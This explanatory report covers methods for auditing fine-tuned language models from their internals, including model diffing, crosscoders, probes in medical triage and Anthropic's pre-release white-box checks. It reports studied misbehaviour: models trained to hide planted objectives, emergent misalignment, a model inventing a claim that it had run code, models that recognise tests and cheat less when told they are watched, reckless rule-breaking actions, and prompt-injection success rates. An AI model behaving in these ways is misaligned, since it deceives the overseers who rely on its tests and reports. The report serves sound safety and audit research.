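| No internal evidence, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is impressive but not very relevant to a buyer. For most of these models, a grade of 2 required little more than naming the general topic, and a hospital already knows that its triage model learned from medical messages. The second column is a better guide because a grade of 4 required specifics, such as the particular false facts the model had learned. At that grade, the agent had a large advantage over black-box questioning but still failed on 70% of the models.

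#### Why the traces fade

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, the model can improve its predictions during training by always expecting cake, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the specialist's activations along the direction δ with the base model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data, as expected, but improved on ordinary text in two of the three models tested, so the bias had been making those predictions worse.

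If that explanation is right, varied training data should weaken the traces, and it did. The researchers mixed ordinary web text with 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents noticeably reduced the traces, and after adding 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one model, Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

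More realistic training had a similar effect. Vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to particular fields showed weaker, partly readable traces, and general chat training left few or none. Engineers often add general data to stop a specialist from forgetting what the base model could do, and this good practice would make this kind of audit less informative. A supplier could also add such data deliberately to hide something. The result is also a reason to give less weight to the successes of internal tools in blind audits, because many of the planted flaws came from training on tens of thousands of documents on one theme.

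A deployer may not know exactly which version of a base model its supplier started from, but the comparison may not need an exact match. Minder and colleagues compared ten altered chat models with the raw models that the chat versions were built from, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before.

### A comparison that needs only output scores

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher and colleagues compare those scores instead of activations. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

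Δ(v, x) = logit_specialist(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

The method takes about 1,000 unrelated texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in every text, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. It then finds which tokens appear on the most lists. A token's score can rise consistently without the token ever becoming likely enough for the model to write it, so ordinary transcripts might not show the change.

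This simple count beat the activation method at every mixture tested, from fine-tuning data alone to two parts ordinary data for each part fine-tuning data. It found more relevant tokens, and the agent that received them described the fine-tuning more accurately. Minder and Dumas also worked on the new method, so the comparison is unlikely to have understated the performance of their earlier one.

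Kocher and colleagues also tried it on the replica of the hidden-objective model, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained not to disclose its 52 reward-model biases. The top tokens, which included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several metals, related to at least a third of the biases. Running the method on Spanish text produced colour words, which related to another bias. But the researchers used the list of biases to match them to tokens. An auditor without the list would have known to ask about recipes and metals, but would still have had to work out that the model adds chocolate to dishes and quotes atomic numbers for no reason.

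These results weaken the case for requiring access to activations when the aim is to find out what a specialist learned. The auditor needs full output scores from both models, and the models must tokenize text the same way. Ordinary chat products don't expose these scores, but a vendor could supply them without sharing weights. A rule could require these scores first and reserve internal access for leads that questioning the models cannot settle.

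### Shared feature dictionaries

An average difference runs everything that changed together. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes into features by learning one dictionary for both models:

h_base ≈ D_base z and h_specialist ≈ D_specialist z

The list of active features, z, is common to both, but each feature has its own direction in each model. The length of that direction shows how strongly the model represents the feature, so the auditor can calculate the specialist's share:

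R = length in specialist ÷ (length in specialist + length in base)

A feature shared by both models has R near 0.5, and a feature found only in the specialist has R near 1. If the rambling-message feature had a length of 0.9 in the triage model and 0.1 in its base model, R would be 0.9 and the auditor would look at the feature early.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Only a few features can be active at once, and training favors those that help reconstruct the most activations, which are usually common features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. The tests covered ten altered models of the same four types that Minder and colleagues used.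 The new crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten, while older crosscoders did so in four to six.

Several of these features passed a causal test. One came from a model trained on false baking advice, including the claim that professionals preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected that claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the feature's direction to its activations. However, Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a feature was relevant. By default, the crosscoder's training data also included the fine-tuning data where available, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

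The method was also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a difference where none existed. This is a very easy test. A regulator would want to know whether the method raises false alarms on a harmless medical fine-tune, which differs from its base model in thousands of legitimate ways.

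When another model tried to infer the fine-tuning from each method's output, Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the activation averages on three types of model and did worse on the cat-loving one. Its advantage is that it yields separate features that an engineer can test or suppress, but it requires training on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models of different designs. It presents crosscoders as a first step that needs rigorous validation, for use alongside red-teaming and behavioural evaluation.

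#### Reference atlases

Training and interpreting a new dictionary for every specialist is a lot of repeated work. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on a panel of four models and reuse it. To audit a new model, they run the same text through the panel and the new model, and fit a matrix D that predicts the new model's activations from the panel's features, z. They then subtract the prediction:

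r = h − Dz

The remainder, r, is whatever the panel's features cannot account for, so a small SAE trained on r should contain mainly features that are unusual in the new model.

For a test with known answers, Wu and Che used LoRA to plant three objectives in versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. One version promoted a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, one argued that the planets move on Ptolemy's epicycles, and one worked the Flying Spaghetti Monster into its answers. Wu and Che ranked features by how much more active the features were in answers showing the objective than in control answers. With the atlas method, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run. On the Mistral versions, the best such feature from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th on average, and the best from a crosscoder ranked 9th. Suppressing the atlas method's top six features cut the planted behaviour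 from 100% of answers to none, although it sometimes made the answers generic.

The comparison favours the atlas in two ways. Wu and Che paired the crosscoder with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, instead of the unmodified Mistral, so the obvious comparison between a specialist and its own base model is missing. More important, the atlas's SAE learned from transcripts in which the model was already promoting the mousse, and an auditor could have found that behaviour by reading them. The experiment shows that the method can locate a known behaviour inside a model, which helps with suppressing or monitoring it, but not that it can discover a hidden one.

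An atlas's results also depend on which models are in the panel. A flaw that all the panel models share will look normal. Conversely, when Wu and Che compared the unmodified Qwen2.5 with four Western-trained models, the remainder contained a cluster of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64% and left 100 unrelated prompts essentially unaffected. Wu and Che call this a difference from the panel, not a defect. The difference was also visible in the outputs, since Qwen had refused every one of the political prompts.

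### What changes in a misaligned model

Comparisons have been most useful scientifically in explaining emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts misbehaving on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced it to features for particular personas, or kinds of character. According to Kassem and colleagues, the OpenAI team ran an SAE on a model before and after fine-tuning, then searched the roughly 1,000 features whose activity had changed most. The relevant features existed in both models but became reliably active only after fine-tuning, so an auditor who looked only for new features would have missed them.

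In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified the directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless in one run and carefully cautious in the other. The answers were identical, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Answers from four unrelated fields gave largely the same small set of directions, or subspace. Nadaf then removed or added this subspace at different stages.

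| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed instead | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, no fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

This is strong causal evidence for one model, with controls in both directions. Timing mattered a great deal. Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace during fine-tuning had no effect.

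The successful intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which fell from 90.2% of answers to zero. In this experiment that behaviour was itself bad advice in one field, so a method that stops a model from acting recklessly would be expected to stop it too. Nadaf also measured the narrow behaviour and the misalignment on the same alignment scale, which makes the drop partly automatic. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept its trained behaviour in full under the same intervention, which is mildly encouraging, though Nadaf does not count it as independent evidence. A medical firm would want to know whether it can train on useful but flawed data, keep the medical skill and lose the misalignment, but nobody has shown that yet.

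Repairs made after training did worse. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona subspace, then added small amounts of the persona direction to its activations. The misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the direction had re-formed inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. A supplier who reports editing out a fault should therefore have to show how hard the fault is to bring back, as well as how the model behaves in normal use.

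The same study tested whether a fine-tuner could spot dangerous data before training on it. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. But a step on ordinary chat data pushed it further than either, so a screen based on this measurement would reject harmless chat data before insecure code.

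Checking the finished specialist looks more promising. Three published models, fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, all shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. A base model's developer could publish that direction, and anyone with the weights could measure how far a new specialist had moved along it. Han and Takahashi found that movement along refusal directions correlated only weakly with lost safety, which is a reason for caution. The check would first need a trial on a few hundred ordinary fine-tunes, with output tests to show which had become misaligned.

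## How far internal findings can be trusted

Auditors can rely on a measurement such as movement along a misalignment direction only after someone has tested it. Several studies from 2026 test probes, steering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and one uses almost the same task as the earlier examples about an invented clinic.

### A triage model and its probe

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general chat model from Alibaba. Physicians had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency, and that 256 were benign. The model wrote a free-text reply to each case, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". By that count the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. They then trained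 linear probes on the activations at each of the model's 28 layers. The best probe, at layer 23, separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

Basu and colleagues subtract a sensitivity of 45% from an AUROC of 0.98 and report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But sensitivity, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could easily have a sensitivity of 45% if the threshold were set very high.

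The paper's other figures allow a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The gap in sensitivity is therefore at least 44 points, which is not far from the headline figure.

A good part of that gap comes from the program that scored the replies. The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was helping a care coordinator, so it often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the program did not recognise. When they added phrases to the program's list, the model's sensitivity rose to 73%. Their own gap shrank to 25 points, and the fairer one to no less than about 17. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, where neither an ambulance nor a same-day appointment is obviously the right response.

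In each round of testing, the probe was also trained on about 320 cases labelled by physicians, whereas the model had only its instructions. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect what the probe picked up about these physicians' definition of a hazard, rather than information that the model contained but did not use.

### Whether the probe was detecting the source

The cases came from two places. A physician wrote 200 of them as short vignettes, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those did. A probe could therefore do well by learning to distinguish invented cases from real ones. If it called every written vignette a hazard and every real message benign, it would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of

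(132/144 + 188/256) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

Basu and colleagues report the model's own detections separately for each source (62 of the 132 written hazards and 3 of the 12 real ones), but they give the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases together.

The pooled AUROC still limits how much the source can explain. The probe ranked 144 × 256 = 36,864 hazard–benign pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means it put roughly 660 of them in the wrong order. The last column below shows the lowest possible AUROC for each kind of pair if all 660 mistakes were of that kind.

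| Hazard | Benign case | Pairs | Lowest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Real | 24,816 | 0.97 |
| Written | Written | 8,976 | 0.93 |
| Real | Real | 2,256 | 0.71 |
| Real | Written | 816 | 0.19 |

The probe's AUROC must have been about 0.93 or higher among the written vignettes, where the source doesn't help identify hazards, so the probe had clearly learned something besides the source. Among the real messages, which are the kind a clinic would receive, its AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 1. Even a separate figure for the real messages would be imprecise, because they include only 12 hazards.

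It is less clear that the probe was detecting anything the model had worked out. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first of the 28 layers, before most of the model's computation. The researchers averaged the activations over all the words in each case, so at that layer the probe had something close to a list of the words used. A classifier that counts words might have done nearly as well without any access to the model. The study does not include this control, which would have been easy to run.

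### Attempts to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models act on the information. Besides Qwen, they used Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, each of which a user can turn up or down. The table shows the best result for each method, with one control.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
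|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Correction direction at layer 22, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Correction direction at layer 23, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The named concepts did no better than random ones. Oddly, the most successful setting switched the hazard concepts off. On average, 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, so the named concepts probably contribute little to the model's answers.

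The correction direction is the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones. The researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations. They call this activation patching at layer 22 and truthfulness steering at layer 23, but the two interventions are nearly the same. Both produced a net gain at high strength but not at low strength. A random direction at half the strength of the best setting corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, so the learned direction probably matters.

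Even the best result left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected, and it may overstate how well steering works, because the researchers tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they used to derive it. The comparison also leaves out the benign cases. Steering that made the model recommend an ambulance more readily would correct missed hazards but also send healthy people to hospital.

The SAE result is the hardest to interpret. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards. No detection changed in either direction, even at double strength. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But their SAE was trained on only 62,662 tokens, compared with about 200 million for each of Kassem and colleagues' crosscoders, and an average of 1,455 of its features were active on each token, too many to be called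 sparse. It was therefore a poor test, though a better SAE might have failed too.

None of the interventions on Qwen used the direction the probe had found, so the study leaves open whether the model uses the information the probe detects. It does show that a very accurate probe gave researchers no ready way to repair the model. The search for a distinct location of MedGemma's medical gain was similarly unhelpful for planning a repair. Basu and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, which is to run the probe alongside the unmodified model and have a person review the cases it flags.

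### Detecting a problem and predicting a failure

A probe used in this way is most valuable if it fires when the answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this on multi-step arithmetic problems in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large, and let the model continue. They used four small models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of five set-ups.

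In all five, a linear probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The controls were stronger than in the triage study. Each corrupted problem had a clean version that differed only in the planted value. The result held when the researchers tested the probe on problems it had not seen in any form. When they left one of the five types of error out of its training, the probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91.

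The same probes performed close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.53, when predicting which corrupted problems would end in failure. A probe can detect corruption by scoring corrupted problems higher than clean ones, but to predict failure, its scores must separate the corrupted problems that end in failure from those that don't. In a clinic, a probe might reliably detect that a message gives two conflicting doses but not whether they will mislead the model.

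This negative result is less decisive than it looks. Goel and colleagues count a failure only when the model solves the clean version of a problem and misses the corrupted one. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so the many problems they missed in both versions count as non-failures. A perfect predictor of wrong answers would score only about 0.6 on this measure. The triage study gives some contrary evidence, since the correction direction separated detected hazards from missed ones with an AUROC of 0.81, but this figure apparently comes from the same cases that defined the direction.

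Goel and colleagues also tested three ways to respond when the probe fires. Asking the model to recheck its work, or having it redo the earlier step, corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score did better. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four answers and spoiled none, but took roughly ten times as much computation. Redoing the earlier step also made the probe fire less often, on about a third of corrupted problems instead of almost all of them, with no matching gain in accuracy. An auditor should therefore not treat a drop in how often the probe fires as evidence that the model's errors have been fixed.

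### False alarms in a medical specialist

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for an alarm of this kind on a real specialist model. SingProbe is a small network that takes activations from three layers of a language model and scores each token as the model writes it. The general version, which looks for harmful content, averaged an F1 score of 0.873 on Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash across eight benchmarks of unsafe responses, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guard model. It flagged about 0.01% of responses to ordinary questions and added less than 0.5% to the time per token. Its training data included the training portions of public safety benchmarks, so it might be less accurate on new kinds of harmful content.

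Medical errors were much harder to detect. Ant Group built a related probe for AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion weights, to catch wrong doses, treatments unsuited to the condition, and treatments unsafe for a particular group of patients. The probe's AUROC was 0.853. The first three columns below give its results at three limits on the false-positive rate, and the last shows what the same rates would mean if 2% of the model's answers were harmful.

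| False-positive limit | Harmful answers caught | Alarms that were correct in the test | Alarms that would be correct at 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 92.3% | 10% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 93.9% | 12% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 96.8% | 20% |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because the test contained a far higher share of harmful answers than a hospital should see. The published rates imply that about 70% of the test answers were harmful. If only 20 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the loosest setting would catch about ten of them and raise 98 false alarms. The strictest setting would raise about ten false alarms but catch only two or three harmful answers.

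Whether either setting is worth having depends on what happens after an alarm. If a pharmacist has to read every flagged answer, 98 false alarms in 1,000 may be tolerable in a hospital ward but unworkable on a public website.

Ant Group used the alarm to trigger an automatic correction instead. The engineers trained a second version of the medical model to make the kinds of mistake they wanted to avoid. After an alarm, the system chooses each word from adjusted scores:

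adjusted score = (1 + α) × specialist's score − α × error-prone version's score

Words that the error-prone version tends to produce therefore become less likely. This correction made 12.6% of the erroneous answers safe and another 12.5% uncertain, but about three quarters remained erroneous, and 1.8% of the safe answers got worse. When the engineers left the correction on all the time, the model's average on two mathematics competitions fell from 66.7 to 60.0. When the alarm controlled the correction, the average did not change. So even an alarm that misses many errors can be useful for limiting an intervention that can lower performance.

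### Whether findings can be reproduced

Alarm rates are easy to check because a second team can rerun the alarm. Claims about what a feature means, or how a model reaches its answers, are harder to check. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three standards for such claims. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, reproducible if other runs and slightly different data give the same finding, and predictive if it shows in advance where the model will fail. They conclude that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards.

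| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, such as Steerling | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements from the literature, not experimental results. The low rating for SAEs has the most support. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) cites work showing that SAEs trained from different random starting points can produce different features, so two auditors could examine the same specialist model and report different features to the deployer. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which a refusal feature found on chat-formatted text did not carry over to web text.

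Feature names can also mislead. A feature may not activate on some examples of the concept it is named for. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic labelling can score highly even on features that come from random structure. An auditor who found a "rambling message" feature in the triage model could run a simple check by retraining the SAE from several starting points and seeing whether the feature came back.

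SAEs have also often done poorly against simpler methods. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on SAE features failed when the data changed. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier work by the same group found SAEs promising when labelled data were scarce or contained errors, though still weak on unfamiliar data. SAEs also helped little in AuditBench, where a black-box tool performed best. One exception is Sieve, a set of SAEs for computer code, which improved a model's performance on tasks involving regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and, its makers reported, beat simpler baselines. SAEs remain a reasonable source of leads when an auditor has no labels to train a probe, but these results give a regulator little reason to require them by name.

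Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility because anyone who fits the same simple classifier to the same activations will get nearly the same result. The interpretation of that result can still be wrong. If Basu and colleagues' probe had learned only to separate written vignettes from real messages, every laboratory that reran it on the same 400 cases would still have confirmed the AUROC.

Lee and colleagues give an example of how two interpretations can fit the same data. A translation model turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. If one neuron determines the masculine form and every doctor in the auditor's sample is a man, the neuron might be responding to "doctor", which would suggest bias, or to "male", which would not. More examples of the same kind can't settle the question, but a sentence about a man with another job could. A lender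 would face the same difficulty if its sample contained a postcode where nearly all the applicants belonged to one ethnic group.

Peer review doesn't reliably catch such problems. Lan and colleagues describe two reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Specialists needed that third study to resolve a disagreement about a research network, so a hospital's procurement office is unlikely to resolve one between two competing reports on a triage model.

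### What causal claims assume

Interventions can rule out some of these alternative explanations, but their results depend on choices that are easy to overlook. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of a model that detects signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. The model's developers have used activation patching to identify the components responsible for an "urgent" label. The auditors check the data, confirm that the altered descriptions are realistic and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. They find no problems in these steps, but they do find one in the metric.

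The developers had measured only the probability of the word "urgent". That probability depends on the scores of all the words the model might produce:

p(urgent) = e^(score of urgent) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all options

In a simplified case with three options, "urgent" has a score of 1, "non-urgent" has 2, and everything else together has 2. The probability of "urgent" is 16%. Suppose that patching a component lowers the score of everything else to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability of "urgent" rises to 24%, which looks like an effect on the diagnosis. But "non-urgent" still scores 1 point higher than "urgent", as it did before the patch.

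When Lan and colleagues' auditors instead measure effects by the difference between the two scores, several components that had seemed important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim, although the experiment was otherwise well designed and its results were reproducible. An audit report that gave an effect's size without the exact formula used to calculate it would therefore be very hard to check.

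Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers tend to call a component "the" mechanism when patching has shown only that changing it is *sufficient* to change the output. Testing whether changes to the component can both restore and remove the behaviour gives some evidence of whether the behaviour depends on it.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The share was higher in papers that searched for circuits (groups of components that carry out a task) than in papers on applied uses. Excluding claims that were rated this way only because of conventional phrasing lowered the overall figure to 47%. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because it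 measures how a reader might take the wording. Wording that can be misread is still a concern for an audit, since the reader may be an official who sees only the summary.

The wording would matter less if papers stated the assumptions behind their conclusions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined 10 deliberately selected papers, then had two people code a set of 30. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports one causal explanation and rules out the others. Many instead treated a good score on a validation measure as if it established the cause. The exact counts depended on the coding rules, and a paper without a dedicated section may still mention its assumptions elsewhere.

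The ablation in the triage example shows what such a section would contain. Removing the length direction reduced the number of flags, so the auditor concluded that the model relied on length. That follows only if the direction carries little besides length and removing it leaves activations the model could normally produce. Otherwise, the number of flags may have fallen because the auditor damaged the model. Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy and assumptions behind it, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. In the triage case, the auditor could replace the length component with its value from a real short message and see whether the number of flags still fell. This would take little extra work, and a buyer's own expert could check it.

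### Where internal evidence is more dependable

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal different aims. But they also say it is unclear whether today's internal methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems, and warn that partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. The survey therefore offers good reasons to fund this research and to try the methods in audits, but only weak support for making approval depend on a mechanistic explanation.

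The evidence is stronger for narrow probes used as alarms. The general version of SingProbe has measured error rates, has been compared fairly with text-based guard models, and takes little compute to run. Goel and colleagues' probe detected types of error that were missing from its training. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes in a production system as an example of careful wording, partly because it reports where the probes fail to generalise. These results support claims such as "this alarm catches about half of dosing errors at a 10% false-positive rate", but not the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because an auditor has no confirmed examples to test against. A developer who knows a test in advance could also train a model to look good on it.

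For most specialists, the main obstacle to validating a probe is likely to be labelled data. Suppose a hospital expects its probe to catch about 90% of hazards and wants to know the true figure to within five percentage points. It would need about 140 confirmed hazards:

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

Six percent of the real messages in Basu and colleagues' study contained a hazard. At that rate, physicians would have to label about 2,300 messages to find enough hazardous ones, and more if the hospital wanted separate figures for children or pregnant patients. The labelled messages would also give the hospital a far better behavioural test of the model than it probably has now, so labelling them would be worthwhile even if the probe added nothing.

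## Internal audits in practice: current uses, costs and access to weights

Most published examples of developers using internal evidence come from those that make large general models, hold their own weights and employ interpretability researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the fullest account. It publishes a long safety report, called a system card, with each major release, and recent cards describe white-box checks.

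### White-box checks before release

The latest checks use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a description in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description:

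h → description → ĥ, with ĥ as close to h as possible

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy rebuilds the activation badly, so training favors descriptions that carry more information. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and a fluent one can still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

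The pre-release review of Claude Opus 4.6 used NLAs and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. In a separate trial on a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with NLAs beat the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. This result suggests that access to the weights can help an auditor who lacks the training data, which the hidden-objective game had left open.

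Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes the procedure. Behavioural monitoring first flagged worrying transcripts. An investigator built on Claude then read them with an NLA, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

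In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had no means of running code. The NLA described this passage as an invented account of an experiment. A careful reader could have seen from the transcript alone that the model ran nothing. The NLA added evidence that the model had made the claim up knowingly, which could affect how an engineer tries to fix the problem.

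A second example shows something that is harder to learn from outputs. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become dependent on it, and it behaved well. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the NLA repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model's visible reasoning mentioned that it might be a role-play or a test only much later. If a model thinks it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will treat real users.

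These findings can't give a rate, because the investigator mostly saw transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version Anthropic released.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 does give rates of evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for spoken or unspoken awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

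A quick output test gives a first idea of whether a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the effect of the line grew from 4 percentage points to 27 between the two versions, while the internal score rose by only 8. A buyer who wants to know whether good test results will last would learn more from the output test than from the internal score, provided that the tester thinks of the right line to add.

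### Whether the findings changed a decision

Anthropic judged that none of the findings from Mythos 5.1's internals indicated a significant misalignment concern, and released the model. Other evidence had clearer consequences. A review of training found that some computer-use exercises had rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and Anthropic removed those exercises from future training runs. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Outside evaluators, not Anthropic's own tests, had caught those incidents.

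Internal evidence may have had more influence on an earlier decision. Anthropic included a white-box section in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of that card, describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing, by a team that included interpretability staff, before the company made the model available in its own agentic tools. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, although it reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware of breaking the rules.

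No developer appears to have reported stopping a release because of a white-box finding alone. So far, these findings have mainly helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its behavioural tests, which is valuable when a model can recognise a test. It is unknown whether a small triage model recognises tests in a similar way, and an auditor could begin with peralice's method, which needs no weights.

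Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for popular open models, and an auditor might try one on a specialist fine-tuned from the same base model. But fine-tuning changes the activations, so the auditor would first have to check how well the NLA still reconstructs them.

### Monitoring in use

Alarms are used more widely in ordinary products than audits are. Anthropic runs what it calls prompt-injection probes in Claude Cowork, an agent product. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or file for an agent to read. The probes check what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. If the probes read activations, as their name suggests, then a commercial product already uses internal evidence to guard against attacks.

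In the published results, the probes look more effective when measured by the share of attempts that succeeded than by the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. An outside firm, Gray Swan, gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With Fable 5.1, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, down from 31. Against a stronger attacker, the probes reduced the share from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

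Without the probes, every successful attack in both tests was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when Fable's safeguards flag a request. An auditor who examined only Fable 5.1's weights would have missed the model where those attacks succeeded. A vendor's triage tool could work the same way, with a cheap specialist for most messages and a general model for the rest, so an auditor should ask which models can answer before requesting weights.

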